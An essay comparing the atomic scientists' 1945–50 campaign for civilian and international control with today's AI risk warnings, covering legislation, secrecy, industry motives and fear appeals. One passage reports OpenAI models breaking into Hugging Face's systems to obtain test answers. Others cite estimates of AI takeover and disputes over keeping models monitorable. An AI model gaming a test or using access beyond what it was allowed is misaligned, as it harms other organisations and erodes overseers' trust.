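The warning about loss of control is in tension with the competition premise in a way that the 1945 argument was not. The bomb gave its owner an advantage, so a government could believe everything the scientists said about the danger and still want more bombs. An AI system that escapes control gives its owner no such advantage. A government that was certain of losing control would have good reason to stop even if its rivals did not, and the competition premise would be much weaker. Racing makes sense only if those doing it doubt the danger or expect large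 gains before they reach it. In 1945 most people accepted the danger and argued over the remedy, but AI scientists still have to convince governments of the danger, and those governments see large benefits in the same technology.

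## Why people listen to the makers of a technology, and why they stop

A government that cannot check a warning itself has to decide how far to trust the people who give it. The makers of a technology can claim that trust on three grounds. They have the technical knowledge to explain what the technology does and how soon others could copy it. They share responsibility for it, and listeners tend to believe people who warn against their own work. They may also have good political judgement about what rival governments want, what a legislature will pass and which risks are worth running.

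Few people in 1945 questioned the atomic scientists' knowledge or their share of the responsibility for the bomb, but neither made them good judges of politics. A physicist could estimate how long Soviet engineers would need to build a reactor, but that estimate didn't help predict whether Stalin would let foreign inspectors see it.

Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and only physicists could work out how likely that was. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* cites the novelist Pearl Buck's recollection that Arthur Compton told her he would have stopped the project if the chance had come out above about three in a million. Hans Bethe later denied that there had been any such chance and said ignition was impossible. Physics could not determine what level of risk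 was acceptable. Compton chose his limit by weighing the end of mankind against a Nazi victory, and the public learned of the question only many years later.

Scientists with the same knowledge could also reach opposite political conclusions. When Congress took up its first bill on atomic energy in October 1945, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, Oppenheimer found it acceptable, but many of their colleagues at the Met Lab and Oak Ridge fought it (Atomic Archive). Twenty years later Oppenheimer spoke of the scientists' "pride of thinking we knew what was good for man" (quoted in Drueding's 2004 thesis on the movement, *The Natural Business of a Scientist*).

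### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

That bill gave the movement its clearest victory. Two War Department lawyers had begun drafting it before Hiroshima, and the army contributed to the text, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly.

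Under the bill, part-time commissioners would have overseen a full-time administrator and deputy, and military officers could have filled both posts. The scientists expected the administrator to be a general and to run everything in practice. They also feared the security rules, which carried heavy fines and years in prison. Groups at Chicago and Oak Ridge argued in a petition that the commission could use these rules to conceal its own decisions, which would leave it "virtually immune from outside criticism". According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, the successor to one of the wartime plants at Oak Ridge, many people there wanted scientists to exchange information freely again now that the war was over.

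May allowed a single day of public hearings, on 9 October, at which Groves, Bush and Conant spoke for the bill. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that Szilard, Urey and the theoretical physicist Edward Condon called the short hearing a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". Limiting the hearings was a mistake, because it gave the three scientists a complaint that a congressman could share without having a view on the science.

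Szilard and others went to Washington and met a caucus of representatives. The new Federation worked from a small office with one secretary, while scientists wrote to Congress and talked to newspapers. Time's *The Atomic Age* described them as behaving like "the world's guilty men" and reported that some talked of breaking the army's security regulations to force a showdown. They also found allies in much larger organisations. The National WWII Museum lists the League of Women Voters, the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Farm Bureau, a veterans' organisation and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, then one of the two major American labour federations.

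May gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October. Szilard and Herbert Anderson, another Met Lab physicist, testified that the bill would keep young scientists out of the field. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican, was already holding up the bill in the Senate. John Snyder, an adviser to Truman, then told the president that the bill did too little for peaceful research and that a good law would have to draw on scientific expertise. Truman withdrew his support for the bill.

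The Senate set up a special committee on atomic energy under Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut. Condon became its adviser, and the senators spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics. McMahon introduced his own bill on 20 December. According to Atomic Archive, Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role was too small, and because it put civilians in charge of the finished bombs.

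The scientists and their allies had to concede a good deal before the McMahon bill passed. Vandenberg added a Military Liaison Committee to advise the new commission on defence. After a spy scandal in February 1946, conservatives in Congress rewrote the section McMahon had titled "Dissemination of Information" and renamed it "Control of Information". The House also wanted a military officer on the commission itself but backed down when the Senate refused, as Time reported. The Senate passed the bill without dissent on 1 June, the House passed it by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

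| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Nine part-time members under whom an administrator held most of the power | Five full-time members, no serving officers | Five full-time civilians |
| Military role | Officers eligible for the top posts | Very small | A liaison committee, and weapons for the armed forces when the president so ordered |
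| Information | Severe penalties for breaches of security | Wide freedom for research | All data on weapons secret from the moment of discovery |

Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had just been in Washington to lobby for complete civilian control, called the revised bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*. On secrecy his gloom was justified. A physicist who worked out a fact about weapons alone, without ever seeing a government document, would have produced a state secret. The Act also cut off the British and Canadians, who had helped to build the bomb. In return the scientists got a civilian commission, a system of national laboratories and a statutory committee of scientific advisers. (This was the committee that Oppenheimer chaired and that Truman overruled on the hydrogen bomb.)

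### Why Congress was easier to persuade than the world

The scientists succeeded on civilian control and failed on international control largely because of whose consent each required. Congress and the president could grant civilian control by themselves, but an international authority also needed Stalin's agreement, and the Federation had no way to lobby him.

The domestic campaign also drew on a distrust of standing armies that Americans had held since the eighteenth century. A farmers' organisation could support civilian control of atomic energy without forming a view of Soviet intentions. McMahon used this distrust by presenting the dispute as civilians against the military. That was a little unfair, since the May-Johnson commission would formally have been civilian too, but it turned an argument about an administrator's powers into one anybody could follow. International control, by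 contrast, required Americans to do something new, giving up a weapon that only they possessed.

The scientists also had experience relevant to the domestic question, since they had worked for years under army secrecy and could testify to its effects on research. None had comparable experience negotiating with the Soviet government.

Yet the senators never accepted the scientists' central claim that there was no atomic secret to keep. According to Time's *The Congress*, they agreed from the start that the United States should keep the secret, and argued only over whether civilians or soldiers should guard it. The movement won civilian control, but the secrecy hurt its international aim, because a country that had just banned sharing atomic information with Britain was badly placed to offer openness to everyone. How much this mattered is uncertain, since the negotiations would probably have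 failed anyway.

### The charge of naivety

Politicians and diplomats who accepted the scientists' technical skill often thought them politically naive, and Zaidi and Dafoe collect several examples. Truman met Oppenheimer in October 1945 and afterwards called him a "cry-baby scientist" who had wrung his hands and said they had blood on them. The diplomat George Kennan, an early advocate of firmness towards Moscow, met members of the movement in August 1946 and reported that they were politically "as innocent as six-year-old maidens". When Einstein campaigned for world government in 1947 and 1948, the State Department remarked that the man who popularised the fourth dimension could think in only two dimensions on the subject of world government.

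Truman's outburst shows how little a scientist's feeling of responsibility can do to persuade a politician. Oppenheimer seems to have expected his guilt to influence the president. Truman, who had authorised the bombings and did not regret them, thought Oppenheimer was only feeling sorry for himself.

Kennan had better grounds for his complaint, because the scientists did tend to assume that a shared danger would produce a common policy. In 1947 Szilard published an open "Letter to Stalin" in the *Bulletin*, asking the Soviet leader to speak directly to the American people. It is unclear what he expected this to achieve. But the scientists understood Congress much better than the Kremlin. When Kennan made his remark, in the month Truman signed the McMahon Act, they had just helped to defeat a bill that the War Department, General Groves and at first the president all supported.

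Some of the scientists also learned from experience. By the middle of 1947 Oppenheimer had concluded that the talks on international control were hopeless, and he asked the American delegate, Frederick Osborn, to withdraw from them. The realists were sometimes wrong too. In early 1946 Truman believed that the American monopoly on the bomb would last a long time, an error the scientists had been warning against since before Hiroshima.

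### Groves, the spy scandal and the loyalty investigations

Truman had taken that belief from Groves. From November 1945, Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His estimate depended heavily on the supply of uranium ore. He had worked to buy up the world's uranium for the United States and its allies, and in December 1945 he estimated that they controlled 97 per cent of world output. He reasoned that without ore, Soviet physicists could not build a bomb, however much they knew.

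No one could argue him out of this, because he treated the purchases as a state secret and did not reveal his main premise. Bush, Conant and Szilard all thought the Soviet Union could find enough uranium, but secrecy rules kept them from making their case properly inside the government. People outside the government assumed that the man with the most secret information had the best forecast. But the Franck committee had already found the weak point using public knowledge, when it doubted that so large a country could lack uranium.

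Secrecy misled the government's own planners too. In January 1946 a military committee drew up a plan for attacking 17 Soviet cities that required 196 atomic bombs. At the end of that year the United States had about seven, by Zaidi and Dafoe's account, and Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were.

The scientists' public standing suffered its first serious blow in February 1946, when news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected. The Canadian authorities arrested 22 people. In a closed session, Groves told McMahon's committee that one of the spies was Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had given the Soviets details of the bomb project. Groves may also have leaked the story to the press anonymously, though some historians suspect the FBI. Groves later played down the importance of this spying.

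Logically, the scandal supported the scientists' case, because if Soviet agents were inside the project, the monopoly would end even sooner than the scientists had forecast. Most people concluded instead that there was a secret after all and that scientists were giving it away, and the movement had no effective response ready. Public opinion moved towards a strong military role, and Truman stopped backing civilian control. Rumours spread that the House Un-American Activities Committee, which hunted for communists, would investigate the scientists at Oak Ridge, and some scientists became less supportive of international control.

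The McMahon Act made matters worse for the people who had fought for it. The section that tightened secrecy also required the FBI to report on the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who was to see restricted data. Many scientists had foreign friends and left-wing opinions, and they now had to satisfy investigators before they could do certain kinds of work.

In March 1948 the House committee called Condon, who had taught physics to McMahon's senators, "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". It never showed that he had betrayed anything. The Justice Department had considered prosecuting Szilard over his letter to Stalin, under a law against private negotiation with foreign governments. The FBI began investigating Einstein in 1950 and eventually collected more than 1,500 pages on him. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that scientists had campaigned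 to create, withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance.

The atomic scientists did not regain their influence when events proved them right. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, about sixteen years earlier than General Groves had predicted. Within six months Klaus Fuchs had confessed to espionage, and many Americans blamed the end of the US monopoly on treacherous scientists rather than on Groves's bad forecast.

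### Warnings from people who run the companies

The atomic scientists had interests of their own. They wanted money and freedom for research, and the fight over the May-Johnson bill was partly about their working conditions. But none of them owned the bomb, whereas some signatories of the extinction statement run the companies that build frontier AI, and their fortunes depend on its success.

Critics suspect that these executives want regulation because it would hurt their competitors more than themselves. Two weeks before he signed the statement, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. A rich company can afford lawyers and audits that a start-up cannot, and licensing might stop developers from releasing models for anyone to download. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google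 DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave AI in the hands of a few companies. Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, made much the same accusation.

The reply is that companies usually deny that their products are dangerous, as tobacco firms did for decades. An executive who says that his product might kill everyone invites regulation and lawsuits and makes customers nervous, and courts have long given more weight to statements that go against the speaker's own interest.

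This reply holds only when a warning requires some sacrifice, and the extinction statement required very little from its signatories, since it asked for no particular action. Hinton gave up more when he left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. Legislation is a harder test. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic cautiously supported the bill after its sponsor accepted some amendments. OpenAI's opposition fits equally poorly with the theory that it gave warnings in order to be regulated and the theory that it thought the danger comparable to nuclear war. The signatories probably did not all have the same motive.

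A self-interested warning may still be true, so the better remedy is to have it checked by people who have nothing to gain. The physicist Adrian Kent proposed this in 2000, after the Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island had asked a committee of physicists whether its new particle collider could destroy the earth. According to AI Impacts, Kent argued that scientists should decide what risk is acceptable long before an experiment and involve experts with no stake in the experiment. Frontier AI has few such experts, because the people who know the most capable models best usually work for the companies that make them, and outside testers see only what those companies let them see.

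### Scientists who reject the warning

LeCun is the most prominent researcher to reject the warning itself. He has argued that large language models, which learn by predicting text, do not understand the physical world and cannot plan well, and that making them bigger will therefore never produce human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to develop AI with a different design.

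He also argues that people seek power because evolution made them a social species with hierarchies, and that engineers have no reason to build such a drive into a machine. In his view, they could instead give an AI system objectives and hard limits that it cannot override. He thinks it is premature to regulate superintelligence before anyone knows how to build it, and has compared this to demanding rules for jet airliners in 1925.

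LeCun's case against language models has weakened. Models of the general kind he thought a dead end now carry out long projects, and in 2026 researchers testing unreleased ones found new weaknesses in the mathematics behind internet security. His argument about motives is stronger, but it may not be enough, because a system can do harm while pursuing a mundane goal. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, they were trying to get the answers to a test, and nothing suggests that they wanted power. LeCun can fairly answer that this is a defect of the present design and a reason to adopt a better one. But his hard limits are still at the research stage, as are the safety methods that Hinton and Bengio hope to see.

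Appealing to motives settles little, because LeCun has commercial interests too. Meta gave away its models and would have suffered under a licensing system, and his new company competes with the developers of language models. If such interests disqualify Altman's warning, they should also disqualify LeCun's reassurance, and few experts would be left to consult.

The disagreement extends well beyond one dissenter. At the end of 2023 AI Impacts listed some estimates of the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the subject, thought that powerful AI built with existing methods was roughly certain to kill everybody. Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and two researchers who call themselves optimists put the chance of a catastrophic takeover at about 1 per cent. In a survey of AI researchers the median answer was 5 to 10 per cent,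 depending on the wording of the question.

Physicists in the 1940s disagreed about world government and the May-Johnson bill, but not about whether an atomic bomb could destroy a city. A minister who asks AI scientists for the technical facts today will get several answers, each supported by a Turing Award winner. That disagreement does not make inaction the safe choice, because the optimists' estimate of 1 per cent is more than three thousand times the risk at which Compton said he would have stopped.

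### The dismissals at OpenAI

In frontier AI, the closest equivalent to Kent's disinterested expert is an outside evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. OpenAI asked METR to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on its own investigation of the break-in.

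OpenAI said it had parted with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni because they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the company said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

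The three researchers' accounts differed from the company's and, in part, from one another's. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. He said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, she had been given access to the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

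Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad behaviour. He said that senior colleagues knew of this work and that he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied leaking a story about the company's Astra model to the press. They asked the company to keep its promise to give outside auditors a place inside the organisation, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how employees may work with outsiders. They worried more that the dismissals would frighten their remaining colleagues.

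Both accounts could be partly true, since people can break an information rule while doing useful safety work. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. If so, the rules may have been less clear than the company says, and someone could more easily have broken one by accident. OpenAI may have legal reasons to keep personnel matters private, and the researchers have reputations to defend. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without the evidence from the company's investigation.

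In that respect the case resembles the 1940s, when an official could discredit a scientist with a charge about secret information that the public could not check. Otherwise it is much milder. The three lost their jobs, but they had less to fear than Szilard and Condon. No government threatened them with prosecution, and within about a week they had published their side in full. The risk for AI policy is that the remaining employees will decide that frank contact with an evaluator is dangerous. Evaluators would then learn less, and governments would depend even more on what the companies choose to announce.

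### The cryptography statement

OpenAI and Anthropic made such a choice on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They saw no immediate threat to the public and urged everyone to move to newer encryption standards, which rest on different mathematics.

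There are good reasons for this secrecy. Researchers who find a security flaw commonly tell the people who can fix it before they publish, because attackers can use a published method immediately, while defenders must first replace their systems. An organisation can also follow the companies' advice to adopt the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, whereas nobody in 1946 could judge Groves's twenty-year estimate without knowing about the uranium ore supplies he based it on.

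Physicists had tried something similar before the Manhattan Project. Szilard pressed his colleagues from 1939 to stop publishing on fission, and by 1940 American journals were holding papers back. He did not foresee that the silence would alert others. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that leading Western physicists had disappeared from the journals, guessed the reason and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. The 2026 announcement may give a rival a similar hint, since anyone who works on the same mathematics now knows that there is something to find.

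Outsiders also have to take the scale of the problem on trust. On 2 December three federal bodies said that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Only the officials and the two companies could explain the difference, and the companies sell the models that made the discoveries possible. The companies say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders cannot check this as long as the companies keep the dates private.

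## Fear and shock as means of persuasion

The atomic scientists used much of their new authority to frighten people. They thought that Americans who understood what an atomic bomb would do to their own city would demand international control, and that the government would then have to seek it. Many people who have warned about AI since 2023 have hoped for something similar.

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to make an audience act, and its author chooses both the description and the remedy. A shock is a frightening event, such as the destruction of Hiroshima, and anyone can argue for what should follow from it. The demonstration of the bomb that the Franck committee proposed in June 1945 would have combined the two, as a shock staged to support one policy. After the bombings in August, the scientists could only interpret a shock that the government had already delivered,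 and they had to compete with everyone else's interpretations.

### "I write this to frighten you"

Harold Urey, who had won the Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering heavy hydrogen, directed research on separating uranium at Columbia University during the war. In January 1946 the popular magazine *Collier's* published his article "I'm a Frightened Man". It opened, "I write this to frighten you. I'm a frightened man, myself" (quoted in Boyer, *Fallout*, 1998). Urey added that all the scientists he knew were also frightened, for their own lives and for the reader's.

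Boyer collected many pieces of this kind. William Higinbotham of the Federation of American Scientists told readers of the New York Times Magazine that in any future crisis they would know that they, their house or their business might disappear in the next second. A Chicago radio station described an atomic attack on the city that ended with troops closing off the ruins and the dead left unburied. In 1947 Reader's Digest ran "Mist of Death over New York", in which a radioactive cloud left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing within six weeks. The total included looters shot by the National Guard and thousands crushed as they fled.

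The campaigners used fear deliberately and discussed its use among themselves. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised one speaker to "scare them a little" and, incidentally, to give them some science. In May 1947 a Reader's Digest editor who wanted Oppenheimer's help with another article wrote to him that fear was probably necessary to break public apathy.

The atomic scientists reasoned that people ignore distant dangers but everyone wants to stay alive, so a vivid enough account of atomic war should reach those whom moral argument does not. Once frightened, these people would demand whatever removed the danger, and the scientists believed that only international control could. The weak point in this reasoning is that frightened people would demand international control only if they already believed that it would work and that the Soviet Union would accept it. If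 they doubted either, the same fear would lead them to seek some other protection.

Several people close to the movement objected to the use of fear at the time. Bohr wanted more emphasis on what nations could gain by cooperating. The New York minister Harry Emerson Fosdick said in a radio sermon that nobody had ever been frightened into real brotherhood. The critic Lewis Mumford thought that audiences would stop listening as the warnings grew louder. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, complained in the summer of 1947 that Americans had heard almost nothing but horror stories for two years, and that people in a panic cannot think. He had a professional reason to prefer cheerful news about the atom, but he had also helped write the plan that the horror stories were meant to promote.

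### Urey and the hydrogen bomb

Writing forty years later, Boyer criticizes the scientists' campaign because fear of dying in an atomic war can lead people to support either international control or a larger arsenal. When the talks at the United Nations failed, only the larger arsenal was still an option, and in January 1950 the public overwhelmingly supported Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb. Boyer concludes that the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood, which most of the scientists hated, grew out of the terror they had worked hard to spread.

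Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, came to much the same view in the *Bulletin* in January 1951. He wrote that the campaign had left Americans "half-educated". They had learned how terrible the bomb was, but not that negotiation was the best way to escape it.

Urey's record fits the criticism. In his chapter of *One World or None*, which Time summarised in 1946, he predicted that an arms race would cost Americans their liberties long before any bombs fell. Generals would run industry in secret, and secret police would hunt for spies throughout the country. He went further that summer in the journal Air Affairs. *An open letter to Dr. Urey* (1946), from a correspondent in Los Angeles, attacks him for writing that the United States might have to fight a war of world conquest to keep other nations from making atomic weapons. This is a hostile paraphrase, and by the letter's own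 account Urey had presented conquest as one of three possibilities, along with stockpiling bombs and international control. He may have meant it as a warning about what would follow if control failed. Even so, he had listed preventive war as an option within eight months of the Collier's article.

In October 1949, a month after Truman announced the Soviet test, Urey said that the Soviet Union would probably wipe out the American lead in about two years. According to *Soviet May Catch U.S. In Bomb Race In Two Years*, he blamed Congress and the public for slowing American research through their mistaken wish to guard the "secret". In January 1950 he publicly supported building the hydrogen bomb. In a statement quoted by Time, he said he was "very unhappy" with this conclusion but did not think the country should intentionally lose the arms race, because it would lose its liberties as well.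 Tom Connally, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, publicly backed Urey's view on 29 January, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Hydrogen Bomb Production* (1950). Truman announced his decision on the bomb two days later.

Urey feared for American liberty in both 1946 and 1950. In 1946 he thought that an arms race would destroy it, but in 1950 he thought that losing the race would. He changed his position because he had stopped believing that a remedy for the arms race was available. He already understood the bomb well, so a better explanation of the physics would not have kept him on the side of restraint.

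But one scientist's change of mind does not prove Boyer's larger claim about the public. Boyer himself lists Soviet policy and anti-communist hysteria among the reasons for the movement's decline. Between 1946 and 1950, communists took power in Czechoslovakia and China, and the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin and tested an atomic bomb. These events would have given Americans reasons to want a hydrogen bomb even if Urey had never written for Collier's. Boyer's claim also depends on the campaign having frightened people, which surveys from the time make doubtful.

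### What Americans thought, 1945 to 1949

In the autumn of 1945 most Americans expected other countries to get the bomb but did not want to share the secret with them. Zaidi and Dafoe report that in October, when only 17 per cent favoured control through the Security Council, 67 per cent wanted the great powers, including the Soviet Union, to agree never to use atomic bombs in war. Such an agreement would have required no inspectors and no concessions from the United States in advance, but it was the kind of paper promise that the Franck committee had dismissed as worthless.

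In *The Politics of Failure*, a doctoral thesis based on more than 500 opinion surveys, Graham (1989) traced one question through the first fourteen months after Hiroshima. Pollsters asked whether the Security Council should control the secret of making bombs or the United States (in most versions, with England) should keep it.

| Who should have the secret? | Aug 1945 | Oct 1945 | Apr 1946 | Oct 1946 |
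|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | 19% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| United States, or United States and England | 73% | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| No opinion | 8% | 12% | 7% | 7% |

Graham's figure for October 1945 is higher than Zaidi and Dafoe's, perhaps because pollsters worded the question in several ways that autumn. By either figure, supporters of UN control were a small minority from the start. Over the whole campaign of articles, broadcasts and lectures, support rose six points and then fell seven.

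The same public supported much of what international control would have involved. In March 1946, 72 per cent thought a world organisation should be able to forbid every country to make atomic bombs, and 75 per cent wanted international inspectors with the right to search any property anywhere. Graham argues that the question of the secret framed the whole debate. Whenever a pollster combined a popular measure such as inspection with sharing the secret, people rejected the combination. The scientists kept insisting, correctly, that there was no secret to share, but this meant they spent much of their effort on the part of their case the public most disliked. Frightening people about the bomb did not help with this, and may have made the secret seem more precious.

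Support for restraint weakened in some respects. In autumn 1945, 48 per cent of Americans preferred to rely on a world organisation rather than making better bombs. By late 1946, only about a quarter wanted to stop making bombs. Pollsters never repeated the same question, so Graham is confident only about the direction of the change.

The best evidence on fear itself comes from surveys that the Social Science Research Council organised in June and August 1946, before and after the navy tested two atomic bombs on empty ships at Bikini atoll in the Pacific. Eberhart (1947) reported the results in the *Bulletin*, relying mainly on long interviews in which people explained their answers. Ninety-eight per cent had heard of the bomb, and hardly anyone doubted its power. Yet half said they were not at all worried, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

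Most of the people who were not worried still accepted that the bomb was dangerous. Only one in seven cited something that might protect them, such as the American monopoly or the hope of a defence. The majority said that worrying was useless, that they were too busy, or that the problem belonged to the government. One man compared living with the bomb to living in earthquake country. Another said that he picked apples for a dollar a bushel and had everything he needed, so the bomb could come. Some people even found the scientists' descriptions reassuring, because they thought that such a terrible weapon would deter every government from starting a war, or would kill them before they noticed.

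Psychologists who study health warnings have since found a similar pattern. Frightening messages work best when they also give people something they can do and convince them it will help. Otherwise, many people try to ease their fear without addressing the danger. A smoker can reduce his own risk by quitting, but the apple picker could not control atomic weapons himself. He could write to his congressman about a plan for international control, but only if he had heard of one. In July 1946, a month after Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations, only 29 per cent of Americans had heard or read anything about it, according to Graham's figures. Eberhart found that a third could not say even roughly what the United Nations was for.

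The Soviet test of 1949 was a second shock, and it moved opinion in a direction one would not expect from Boyer's account. Pollsters had already asked twice whether people would favour international control if it required particular sacrifices once the system was working, and they asked again in October 1949.

| Would favour control even if it meant | Feb 1947 | Oct 1947 | Oct 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
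| Ending production of bombs | 53% | 59% | 68% |
| Destroying all existing bombs | 39% | 40% | 57% |
| Admitting UN inspectors | 67% | 79% | 77% |
| Placing atomic factories under an international agency | 51% | 55% | 54% |

The 1949 questions specified that all other countries would do the same, which probably explains part of the rise. Still, there is no sign here that fear had made the public give up on control. Three months later the public applauded the hydrogen bomb. Many people evidently wanted an agreement or, failing that, a bigger bomb, which was roughly Urey's position too. Fewer than 15 per cent had thought the chances of an agreement good in October 1947, and in January 1950 Truman could offer them a bomb programme but no treaty.

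### A fear that produced a treaty

Fear later helped produce an arms agreement. From 1954, American hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific spread radioactive material around the world, and reports followed that milk and children's teeth contained strontium-90, which can cause cancer. Campaigners mobilised public alarm, which Boyer considers crucial to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, under which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground.

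The campaign against fallout had advantages that Urey lacked. Fallout was already in the milk people drank, and the remedy was easy to describe and matched the harm, since stopping tests in the open air would stop the fallout. But the treaty did little more than stop these tests. Testing continued underground, the arsenals kept growing, and public interest in nuclear weapons declined once the milk was safe.

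In the early 1980s fear of nuclear war rose again, and a mass movement called for both superpowers to freeze their arsenals. In March 1983 President Reagan responded with the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down missiles with lasers and other new weapons. In Boyer's judgement this undercut the freeze campaign. Reagan accepted the public's fear but offered a different remedy, one that required no agreement with Moscow.

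### Experiments on AI warnings

AI campaigners can test their messages before using them, which the atomic scientists could not do. Researchers have mostly studied whether talk of extinction makes people act and whether it distracts them from the harm AI already does.

Researchers who study bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers often argue that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from immediate harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit, and measured their concern about different dangers. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more.

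That result is about individuals who have just read a headline. Legislators, newspapers and funders have limited time and money, so one subject can crowd out another in their work even if it does not in a reader's mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this reservation about the experiments and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), however, questions whether warnings of extinction caused the hype and investment that critics blame on them. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused the warnings.

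The evidence on whether such warnings move people to act is less encouraging for the campaigners. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about extinction had the least in every demographic group. This does not contradict Hoes and Gilardi, because a headline can make people more worried without moving them to act. The team works for campaign and advocacy organisations and was arguing for a strategy, so an independent replication would be useful. Intentions stated in a survey are also a poor guide to behaviour.

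The same paper describes a public much like the one Eberhart interviewed. Around 60 per cent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and most favour strong regulation. But when Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the extinction statement and the pause letter. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, who had confided in a chatbot.

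Their explanation relies partly on terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of death defend their existing beliefs and push the reminder away. The evidence for the theory is weaker than they suggest, since a large group of laboratories reported in 2022 that they could not reproduce one of its standard results. They also argue that nobody has experienced an AI takeover, whereas people who saw the television film *The Day After* in 1983 knew what had happened to Hiroshima. Eberhart's interviews count against this. In August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, most Americans had seen pictures of a ruined city, yet half of them were not worried at all. A feeling of helplessness explains both cases better.

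Campaigners have moved from open letters towards mass media. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is as pure a fear appeal as Urey's. A documentary about the dispute, *The AI Doc*, reached cinemas in 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues would prefer a campaign about work, relationships and children. They expect that people roused by these subjects will demand wider rules that also reduce the largest risks.

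The history of the test ban suggests that appeals to concrete harms will only partly work. People mobilise readily against a concrete harm, but they then want a remedy for that harm. Parents angry about chatbots may get age limits and warnings, and a company could comply with all of them while training a much more dangerous model. Campaigners who care mainly about superintelligence would need to show why a rule that protects children also restrains the company's next model, and often it does not.

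### The window of 1945 and 1946

Even if a shock does little to change mass opinion, it can open a window of opportunity, a short period in which officials seriously consider proposals they would normally think extreme. Zaidi and Dafoe think such periods are most likely when a technology is spectacularly disruptive and people already feel that ordinary international politics has failed. Both conditions held in August 1945. The war had killed tens of millions, governments were founding the United Nations and a new monetary system, and scientists were organised and famous.

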